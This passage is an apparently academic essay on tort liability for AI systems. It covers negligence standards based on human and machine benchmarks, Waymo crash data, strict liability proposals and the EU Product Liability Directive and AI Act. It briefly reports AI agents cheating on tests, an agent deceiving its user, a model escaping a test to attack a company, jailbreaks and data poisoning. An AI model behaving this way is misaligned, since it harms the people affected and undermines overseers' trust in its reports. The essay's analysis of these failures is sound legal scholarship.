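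Abbott probably overstates the difference. American courts often apply the risk-utility test to a product's design, so a supplier would not automatically pay for all 80 crashes. But a claim about the design of driving software is likely to be slower and more expensive than one about a driver who ran a red light, and his proposal would make the two more alike.

Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier that proved its system safer than a reasonable person would face negligence instead of strict liability. The court would look at what the machine did, not how engineers designed it, and ask whether a reasonable person would have avoided the accident. The supplier would still pay any damages, since a computer owns nothing and lawsuits do not deter it. Abbott limits the rule to machines that do a person's job and determine for themselves how to do it. A self-driving car qualifies because its passenger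 chooses the destination but not how the car gets there.

The accident rate therefore determines only which rule applies. Suppose a car that is much safer than people on average hits a pedestrian in broad daylight because its software did not recognise her. A reasonable driver would have seen her, so the supplier would be liable. If a cyclist had swerved in front of the car too late for anyone to stop, the supplier would owe nothing. A reasonable person would often have avoided the strange errors that machines make, so Abbott's test makes suppliers liable for many of them.

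### Holding people to the machine's standard

Abbott argues, more radically, that once machines are safer than people and practical to use instead, courts should judge human defendants by what a computer would have done.

In Abbott's example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour on dry pavement, and the driver hits the child. A driver who takes a second and a half to react covers 88 feet before braking and may need another 75 to stop, so a jury today might well excuse her. But if the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software is driving, she would be liable under Abbott's standard, however carefully she had been watching the road.

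Abbott answers the objection that it is unfair to make someone pay damages when she did her best. He says the law already does this to people of below-average ability, such as the hayrick owner in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. He thinks everyone will be "hasty and awkward", in Holmes's phrase, compared with a good enough computer. People could still drive, but at their own risk, and their insurance would probably become much more expensive.

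He makes exceptions where no suitable machine existed, the defendant could not get one, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation. If a perfectly safe self-driving car cost $1 million, nobody would be negligent for failing to buy one.

Abbott also considers, but rejects, a simpler rule that a reasonable person would let a machine drive. In his example, self-driving cars are ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe on icy roads. A woman driving herself crashes on black ice, though she drove as well as any reasonable person could. The simpler rule would make her liable for driving at all. Abbott's rule compares her with a computer at the moment of the accident, and would excuse her if the computer would have crashed too.

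The same comparison could excuse someone who does not deserve it. Suppose a driver is looking at her phone and hits a man in fancy dress, whom the software would also have failed to recognise. Read literally, the reasonable computer standard would excuse her. Abbott could avoid this result, because he says in a footnote that malfunctioning computers would not be "reasonable" computers. But a court would then have to distinguish a malfunction from an ordinary weakness, such as poor driving on ice. The obvious test is whether a person would have coped, so courts could not abandon the human standard altogether.

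Abbott expected the new standard to be easier to apply because he thought computers were more predictable than people. An engineer can replay a crash in a simulator with the same software, which nobody can do with a driver. But tiny changes to an image can alter what a neural network recognises, so the result of the replay may depend on details of the scene that nobody recorded.

Eventually, he would hold machines to the standard of other machines. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, for instance, the court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. He leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, average or safest technology, though the choice could determine whether Audi is liable.

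### Diamantis's combined rate

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) goes further and makes the accident rate itself the test of negligence. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks comparing AI only with people would set the bar too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, because too few similar systems exist. He would therefore call a system negligent if it injures people more often than the combined average for all humans and machines engaged in the same type of conduct.

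As a formula, the bar is

(1 − s) × h + s × m

where h is the human rate of injury, m is the average machine's rate, and s is the machines' share of the activity. Suppose people drive 90 million miles at 2 injury crashes per million miles, and machines drive 10 million miles at 1 per million. There are 180 + 10 = 190 crashes in 100 million miles, so the bar is 1.9. A new system that has 1.95 crashes per million miles is negligent, although it is slightly safer than people. If people and machines each drive 50 million miles at the same rates as before, there are 100 + 50 = 150 crashes, and the bar falls to 1.5. If machines did all the driving, the bar would be 1, and any system worse than the average machine would be negligent.

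Diamantis argues that this standard would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others, but this is only roughly true. Suppose the system with a rate of 1.95 took over 20 million miles from human drivers. It would replace 40 crashes with 39, but the company would have to pay for all 39, so it might not release the system. The standard works as intended only if new machines replace humans and older machines in proportion to their current shares.

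A standard based on the combined rate is also less demanding than it seems when one company supplies all the machines, because that company's own crashes count towards the average. A sole supplier exceeds the average only if its rate exceeds the human rate. In the first example, it could let its rate rise from 1 to 1.99 without becoming negligent, because the average would rise to 1.999.

In Corporate Crime Reporter's 2024 interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepts that, under this standard, a company is not liable when its self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone, as long as its system causes fewer accidents than the baseline. Abbott would ask whether a reasonable driver would have avoided that accident, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would probably let a jury decide the case.

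A company with an accident rate just below Diamantis's threshold pays for none of its crashes, while one just above it pays for all of them. Companies near the threshold would therefore have a very strong reason to improve. A company well below it would have little reason to prevent another crash, at least until its competitors improved enough to lower the threshold. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, even a very safe company can be negligent for leaving out a cheap precaution.

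### Human benchmarks in driving rules

Some safety rules for self-driving vehicles already use human benchmarks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is based on an existing standard, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. The second concerns total harm and is closer to Diamantis's view.

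The government published draft principles in June 2026. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the commissions that review British law had considered three standards: a vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer.

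The department proposes the first standard, which it considers stricter than the average driver's because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents wanted a higher standard because machines never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable one, and that adding a higher standard to international requirements would delay vehicles that might save lives.

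The draft describes good driving in terms of behaviour, not crash statistics. It mainly covers vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Judging behaviour makes sense for a vehicle that has not yet driven enough miles to have a meaningful accident rate. But it has the same weakness as giving a machine an ordinary driving test, and British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use.

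The draft does include some principles specifically for machines. For example, a vehicle must operate only in the places and conditions it is authorised for. The Act also requires an annual assessment of how the self-driving fleet performs, which may reveal failures that the original tests missed.

The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expected the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027. They were still a draft when members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the transport minister confirmed regulators would keep monitoring vehicles on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft did not cover the competence of technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A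 badly refitted camera might make a self-driving car dangerous in a way that it would not make a careful human driver dangerous.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a mathematical model of an attentive human driver to work out which collisions a system should be able to avoid. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds, the braking builds up to about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

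If the other car is travelling 20 kilometres per hour more slowly, the model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres when that car starts to cut in. The automated system should therefore avoid a collision if the gap is 15 metres, but a collision at 5 metres does not count against it, because an attentive person would have crashed too.

The model driver never looks at a phone or falls asleep, so the regulation sets a standard above average human performance. But the model covers only a few familiar situations, such as a car that cuts in or brakes suddenly. It cannot be used to test whether a system will brake for a shadow or follow a lorry into roadworks. The department expects a broader UN regulation on automated driving to take effect in early 2027 if it is adopted. That regulation would require systems to be as safe as a competent and careful driver more generally.

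### Waymo's record

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, provides some of the best evidence that a machine can beat a human benchmark. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It also found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer for cyclists and for motorcyclists. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, also based on Waymo's data, found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury.

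*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports a newer analysis by the company, in which Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that people would have had. Waymo would easily meet Diamantis's standard, even if machines already did half of all driving at Waymo's rate, which would put the bar at 59.

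A useful benchmark must compare machines with people driving on similar roads, and preferably in similar weather and at similar times of day. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles in cities and 1 on freeways, and drive equally far on both, so that their average is 2.5. A machine that drives only on freeways and has 2 injury crashes per million miles would beat that average despite having twice the crash rate of people on the same roads.

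Even 270 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. When Abbott was writing, crashes killed more than 37,000 Americans a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so ordinary human driving would lead to about three deaths in 270 million miles. A company could have no deaths or six over that distance partly by luck. Injury crashes are much more common and give a clearer result, but a system that is good at avoiding injuries may not be equally good at avoiding deaths.

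### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

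These incidents did not affect Waymo's injury rate, so a regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit somebody, perhaps a construction worker. California treated the behaviour itself as a warning. Police do much the same with human drivers when they stop a motorist for driving around a roadblock, regardless of her accident record.

Someone who judges machines by their accident rates could reply that the ban may do more harm than good. People who cannot take a driverless car on the freeway may drive themselves or hire a human driver. If Waymo's cars were as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are overall, keeping them off would cause injuries that nobody would blame on the regulator. This is a serious argument, but most of Waymo's miles have probably been on city streets, so its overall record is weaker evidence about freeways.

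An accident rate also describes past driving, but a car's software can change. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of the two problems behind the recalls had no fix yet. An update can give every car in a fleet a new flaw that the earlier record does not reflect.

Shared flaws also make averages misleading. Suppose people would cause 1,000 crashes a year in some region. Machines cause only 200 in a normal year, but each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that a shared flaw causes 60,000 more. The expected number of machine crashes is 200 + (60,000 ÷ 50), or 1,400 a year, which is more than people would cause. Yet there is about an 82 per cent chance of ten years without such a disaster, during which the machines would appear 80 per cent safer. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake in the same week, so their past record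 is a better guide to the future. Real companies can often stop a fleet before a flaw causes so many crashes, but even a long record may not include a rare shared failure.

### Who gets hurt

Another objection applies even if the average is accurate. Suppose human drivers cause 100 crashes a year in a city. Machines replace them and cause 50, including 40 of the familiar kind and 10 that no ordinary driver would have caused. The city is much safer, but the victims of those 10 crashes would have been safe with any ordinary driver. Selbst's hospital, which halved its misdiagnoses with AI but harmed different patients, presents the same problem.

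Under Diamantis's standard, none of the 50 victims could recover damages for negligence. The 10 could reasonably complain that they are bearing the harm for everyone else's safety. Counting such victims would require comparing human and machine errors case by case, because their number can't be calculated from the two totals.

Supporters can reply that keeping human drivers would also have victims. At least 50 people a year now avoid a crash, though nobody can identify them. Before the change, a resident who did not know which group she would end up in would presumably have chosen a city with 50 crashes over one with 100. Abbott similarly suggests that most consumers would rather avoid an injury than have a better chance of being compensated for one.

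This reply works best when everyone shares the new risk. Suppose that wheelchair users make up 5 per cent of the people at risk, and that human drivers hit them in about the same proportion, in 5 of the 100 crashes. Machines hit them in 2 of the 40 familiar crashes, but also in all 10 of the new ones, which happen because the software recognises wheelchair users poorly. Their risk has more than doubled, from 5 crashes to 12, even though the total number of crashes has halved. They would have good reason to reject the switch to machines.

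Regulators can reduce this problem by calculating separate rates for different groups and conditions. Waymo's earlier figures are reassuring here, since pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all much safer. But regulators have to think of a group before they can measure its risk. A model's fault may affect people in reflective clothing or on unusual bicycles, and a police report may not record either detail.

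Abbott's approach would do more for the 10 victims, because a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have avoided each crash. But a company whose machines halved the number of crashes would still have to pay for the strangest ones. Abbott could answer that this treats the company no worse than a very good human driver, who must also pay when she makes a careless mistake.

### When the professionals use the model

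In criticising proposals to hold developers liable whenever their models are "negligent", Ramakrishnan raises a different difficulty, with the benchmark itself. Some AI systems produce an answer without any reasoning that a court could examine, so it is tempting to call a model negligent if its error rate is worse than some average.

He imagines that nearly all competent doctors use a certain model to diagnose an illness. The model makes a mistake, a patient is injured, and she sues the developer. If the court compares the model's error rate with the profession's, it is mostly comparing the model with itself. Suppose doctors without the model misdiagnose 10 per cent of patients and the model misdiagnoses 5 per cent. If doctors use it for 90 per cent of patients and follow its advice, the profession's error rate is 5.5 per cent. If they use it for every patient, the rate is 5 per cent. If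 a bad update then raised the model's error rate to 8 per cent, the profession's rate would also rise to 8 per cent, so the model would still look average.

A defender could have the court keep comparing the model with the human rate from before it arrived, which is 10 per cent in this example. That solves the circularity, but the developer could then let its model deteriorate from 5 per cent to 9 per cent without consequences. The old figure would also become less relevant as treatments and patients changed. Measuring again how doctors perform without the model might not help, because they may have lost some of their skill.

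Abbott would eventually compare the model with its competitors. This works better if there are several independent competitors, and it would not work if most of them relied on the same underlying model.

### Agents with no obvious comparison

The human benchmark works best for narrow tasks that many people have done, and is much harder to apply to general-purpose agents. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. Few households have employed a person to control their heating, locks and appliances all day, so there is no natural human rate of house fires to compare it with. In another of his examples, somebody asks a coding agent to build a replacement for a banned video site, and the agent fills it with illicit pornography it generated. It is unclear which human programmers would be a fair comparison.

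It is also not obvious which other agents to include. A court could compare models with the same architecture or the same computing power, or agents that do the same job. It would also have to decide whether to compare the models alone or the complete systems, including tools and instructions that another company may have added. Ramakrishnan thinks there is often no principled way to choose. He would return to asking whether the developer took reasonable care when it released the model.

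Published test results show how much depends on the choice. Gray Swan (December 2026), in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. Five of the models had these rates:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
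| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The average of these five rates is about 25 per cent, so Gemini 4 Neon would pass comfortably. If the comparison included only the three best models, the average would be 4.3 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon would fail. Claude Fable 5.2 would pass both tests, the second only narrowly. Weighting the models by how much people use them would produce a third threshold. A human cheating rate might settle the matter, but a court would first have to decide which people to test, how much to pay them and whether to tell them that someone was watching.

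These figures do not measure injuries either. Deleting a failed software test and sending a customer false safety records would each count as one case of cheating, although the second is much more dangerous. An agent that rarely cheats may also do more total damage than one that cheats often if far more people use it.

Diamantis compares actors engaged in the same type of conduct, so a court could judge each of a general-purpose agent's jobs separately instead of relying on one accident rate for everything it does. If an agent answers questions about medicine doses, for instance, researchers could give the same questions to pharmacists and compare the rates of dangerous answers. Such comparisons would be useful for common tasks with clear right and wrong answers. But if an agent combined a dozen tasks in a way no employee ever has, a court would have no human rate for comparison.

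## The view that strict liability or advance rules are needed

A court that has no human accident rate for comparison may also not know what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Some scholars therefore prefer strict liability, which holds developers liable however careful they were, while others want process rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. The European Union is introducing both strict liability and process rules.

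### Dynamite, tigers and frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to such activities, which they call abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when done carefully.

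*Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”* summarises two faults he sees in current American law. A victim must prove negligence, and the law severely limits punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter.

The need to prove negligence matters most when failures are strange. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on an unusual test that would prevent $3 million of expected harm. Skipping the test is negligent under the Hand formula. But if only the developer's engineers know that such a test is possible, no victim will be able to point to it in court, and the developer saves $1 million by skipping it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so running the test leaves it $2 million better off, even if no victim or judge knows the test exists.

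*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability's key advantage is that it directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, who thinks the norms of AI development are still too young for courts to rely on existing tort law. Frazier's objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because a court applying strict liability does not ask whether the developer followed good practice.

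The comparison with dynamite is imperfect. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it carries a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Only a few companies train frontier models, but using AI has become ordinary, and courts have long refused to treat driving as abnormally dangerous because so many people do it. A court would have to define the dangerous activity as training and releasing the most capable models. Weil allows for such a distinction; according to Ramakrishnan, his forthcoming article suggests that a stricter standard might apply to foundation models than to single-purpose models.

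Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous, so a court would also have to decide which kind that is for a general-purpose model. If it named cyberattacks and help with weapons, the rule would not cover deaths like those in Calo's garage example. If it decided that frontier models are dangerous because nobody can predict what they will do, the rule would cover almost any injury. How broadly a court describes the harm could therefore decide these cases, as it does many negligence cases.

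### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

Compensation cannot deter the worst disasters, because no developer could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. Weil would have courts award punitive damages in smaller, related accidents, so that developers pay for these risks before a disaster happens.

For example, suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The same flaw carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $2 million. If the accident happened, the developer would normally owe $2 million. To make it take the disaster into account as well, a court could add punitive damages of

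$10 million ÷ (1/100) = $1 billion

Before the release, the developer would then face a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1.002 billion, or $10.02 million on average. That equals the expected cost of the accident and the disaster together.

Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury believed an expert who estimated it at 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $10 billion.

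Weil also recognises that a developer might prevent the small accidents without making a disaster much less likely. He calls this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident also reduce the risk of the disaster. This might include a case where an agent deceived its user to finish a task, if training it to be honest would help prevent both, but probably not one where an agent misread a calendar.

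Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If a flaw first appears in a catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to impose damages for it. Weil discusses what legislators could add, including compulsory insurance, a safety fund that would receive part of any punitive damages, and a clear announcement that strict liability will apply before the first such case arises.

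### The European Product Liability Directive

No American legislature has adopted Weil's scheme, but a milder form of strict liability is about to cover AI in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It would apply to Abungu's home agent, which turned on a stove at 3 a.m. and started a fire, if the agent went on sale in Germany the following week.

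Article 4 of the directive lists software as a product, so the resident can claim against the agent's manufacturer without proving negligence. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. American law is less settled. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

Article 6 of the directive limits the types of damage people can claim for. The resident could claim for burns, ruined belongings, lost personal data and medically recognised psychological harm. Heyneman could not use the directive to recover what he paid to attend Davos, and the Air Canada passenger could not have recovered his fare, because both losses were purely financial. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

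Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must take into account how people could foreseeably use the product and any ability it has to keep learning after release. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but it applies to how people use the product, such as letting a home agent run while they sleep, and not to how the product fails.

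The resident still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by telling courts to presume some of it:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | A defect |
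| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. The stove is an easy case because an agent that heats an empty kitchen at night has obviously malfunctioned, even if nobody finds out that it misread a calendar.

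Selbst's patient, whose doctor relied on a program that gave a plausible but wrong diagnosis, would find it harder to establish a defect, because a wrong answer from a program known to be imperfect is not an obvious malfunction. She could argue that the program was too complex for her to prove a defect, but she would still have to show that one was likely. Evidence that a rival program made slightly fewer mistakes would not be enough, because under Article 7 a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. If she did establish a defect, the court would presume that it had caused her misdiagnosis, and the manufacturer would have to argue that most such patients would have been misdiagnosed anyway. Under American law, she would have to prove that the defect caused the misdiagnosis.

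Article 9 helps the claimant get that far. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. This partly serves the same purpose as Rane's presumptions, since a company that fails to produce the evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective.

The directive also applies to jailbreaks, although it does not mention them. Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a stranger jailbroke the home agent and a defect in its safeguards let him start the fire, the resident could recover the whole loss from the manufacturer. If the resident jailbroke it himself, the court could reduce or deny his compensation.

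### Defects that science could not have discovered

The development risk defence bears directly on strange failures. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence fits cases like *Doughty*, where nobody knew at the time that heat could make the asbestos cover erupt.

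The defence for undiscoverable defects is narrow. The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that it depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of normal industry practice. A developer could not defend skipping a test by showing that its competitors skipped it too. Researchers have published work on adversarial inputs for more than a decade, so a developer whose system misread an altered road sign would struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable.

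It might reply that the weakness was well known but that this sign was not. The outcome would then depend on whether the court treated the defect as a general vulnerability to altered images or as a failure on one pattern among billions. The general description seems more natural, since an engineer would try to repair the general vulnerability, but courts have yet to decide such a case.

The defence also weakens with time. It takes account of what was known throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a company that can send out updates still has control. If a flaw comes to light in March and the company has not repaired it by June, the company cannot rely on what scientists knew when the product went on sale. Article 11 also prevents the company from escaping liability by arguing that the defect arose later, if the cause was its own update or a missing safety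 update. The first victim of an unknown flaw may therefore recover nothing, while later victims of the same flaw in other copies have a good claim.

The first victim's chances of compensation depend on the country, because member states may depart from this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. Finland's draft omits it. Under the directive's rules, a family in Berlin might receive no compensation for a fire that no scientist could have predicted, while a family in Helsinki would be compensated.

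### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have to pass theirs by 9 December 2026. Most will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer tally, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has since passed its new law, in the week of 9 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands were also aiming for the autumn.

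Austria is among the countries behind in implementing the directive. It consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that no government bill had reached parliament. Until a late country passes its new law, people injured there will have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

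The new rules may not cover injuries during development anywhere, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company attacked by a model that escaped from a test, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, could not use it anyway. Weil's proposal would cover such cases because it applies to training as well as release.

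The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who compared AI to a phone charger and said "we never call it innovative" if one explodes in your house.

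### Benefits that go to other people

The main economic objection to strict liability, made by Ramakrishnan, is that a developer would have to pay for all the harm its model does while earning only a small share of the value it creates. The problem is especially clear with defensive tools. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the owner repairs it, millions of people become safer, and nearly all of them pay the developer nothing. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, strict liability could make the developer pay for all the damage. The developer might then withhold the model, even though the public would be safer with it.

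Blasting companies can usually add the cost of accidents to their prices, because the builder who needs a tunnel pays for the dynamite. A developer can do the same when the people who benefit are its customers, as with a driverless taxi service or a paid medical adviser. The objection to strict liability is therefore strongest for systems that protect strangers and for free models, where the people who benefit don't pay. But if victims bear their own losses, they subsidise a service that benefits everybody else.

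The objection applies less to the European directive than to Weil's proposal. The directive makes manufacturers liable only for defective products, and a security tool that works as it should is not defective simply because a criminal used it. But the directive therefore excludes some victims whom pure strict liability would compensate, such as the patient harmed by a good but imperfect program.

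### Rules that name machine failures

Either form of strict liability applies only after someone has been hurt, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties earlier. Article 15 (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires developers to give high-risk systems, such as those used in biometrics, employment and education, an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must also declare the accuracy in the instructions. Each system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or its surroundings, and backup plans can help meet this requirement.

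The article also lists failures that people do not have. Where appropriate, developers must guard against data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component), and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", termed adversarial examples or model evasion in the article. For example, a forger may be able to make a face-recognition system confuse two faces by changing every point of a photograph by a hundredth, which cannot fool a border guard. Because legislators have already anticipated such attacks, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that no reasonable person would have thought of them.

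The article does not mention jailbreaks or hallucinations by name. The duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities probably covers jailbreaks, and invented facts are a failure of accuracy. But many AI products are not high-risk under the Act, so an airline's chatbot could invent a refund policy without breaching Article 15. The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models.

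No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products. An amending regulation, which came into force in July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

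The delay also affects people who sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Article 15 could well become such a rule, much as a safety statute can play a similar role in American negligence per se cases. But claimants will not be able to use Article 15 for roughly the first year of the new liability regime.

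### Why a defender of negligence wants regulation

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but he thinks the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models, and that neither judges nor legislators can adequately solve this by changing the liability rules. He therefore considers regulation before any harm occurs "urgently required". Such regulation would give government bodies or credibly neutral experts the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks.

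A process rule can cover how a company searches for unexpected behaviour instead of listing known attacks. An inspector can check the search without knowing in advance what it will find. California and New York have taken a step in this direction with laws that require developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but Ramakrishnan still calls current advance regulation "anemic".

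He, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung had earlier argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil replied that tort law should be the centrepiece. They disagree partly about what outsiders can know. A regulator has to decide what to demand from a developer that understands the model better, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to establish the harm and its cause. But the court can act only after the harm has happened, and Weil's concession about disasters without warning leaves a large role for regulation.

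### Compliance on paper

Unlike strict liability, process rules require legislators to decide what developers must do before anyone knows what will go wrong. Article 15 of the EU AI Act could name adversarial examples because researchers had studied them for years, but legislators could not have written a similar clause about a failure nobody had yet seen. They can use broader wording, such as Article 15's requirement of resilience to errors in general, but then developers may not know what the law requires.

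*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds the required levels of robustness and cybersecurity vague, and notes that developers cannot anticipate every attack and that the Act tolerates some remaining risk. A developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards, the technical specifications that accompany the law, is presumed to comply. This gives the developer some certainty, but a system could pass every test in a standard and still fail on an input that nobody considered when writing it.

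In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues against all technology-specific rules. He thinks that regulators cannot gather enough information about a fast-moving technology, that large companies will influence the rules in their own favour, and that slow procedures will keep outdated rules in place. He would leave new technology to general principles such as those of tort law. His criticism is more convincing against detailed technical requirements than against a duty to report incidents, which would give regulators some of the information he says they lack.

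A company can also produce the right documents without making anything safer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though companies followed formal procedures. But in aviation, developers must document software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this has made complex systems safer without stifling innovation. The difference seems to be whether someone independent checks the documents against the machine.

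American courts are unlikely to let compliance with a standard settle a lawsuit. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and that breaking a standard was rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. They expect courts to be especially cautious with AI standards, because these are being written before engineers have settled practices or much experience of accidents. Under the European directive, a manufacturer also cannot escape liability just by showing that it obeyed the rules. It would have to prove that obeying them caused the defect.

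### Different rules for different settings

Legislators can also combine the two remedies. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 article by Matthew Scherer, who proposed that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a specialised agency had not certified as safe. This would give developers a reason to submit their systems for inspection, and people harmed by uncertified systems would not have to prove negligence.

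Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), reject the search for a single rule. They are less worried than many scholars about being unable to see inside an AI system, because much of tort law depends on outcomes and conduct rather than anyone's state of mind. A court can decide whether a self-driving car's design was defective, or whether a chatbot's statement was defamatory, without reconstructing how the software reached its decision.

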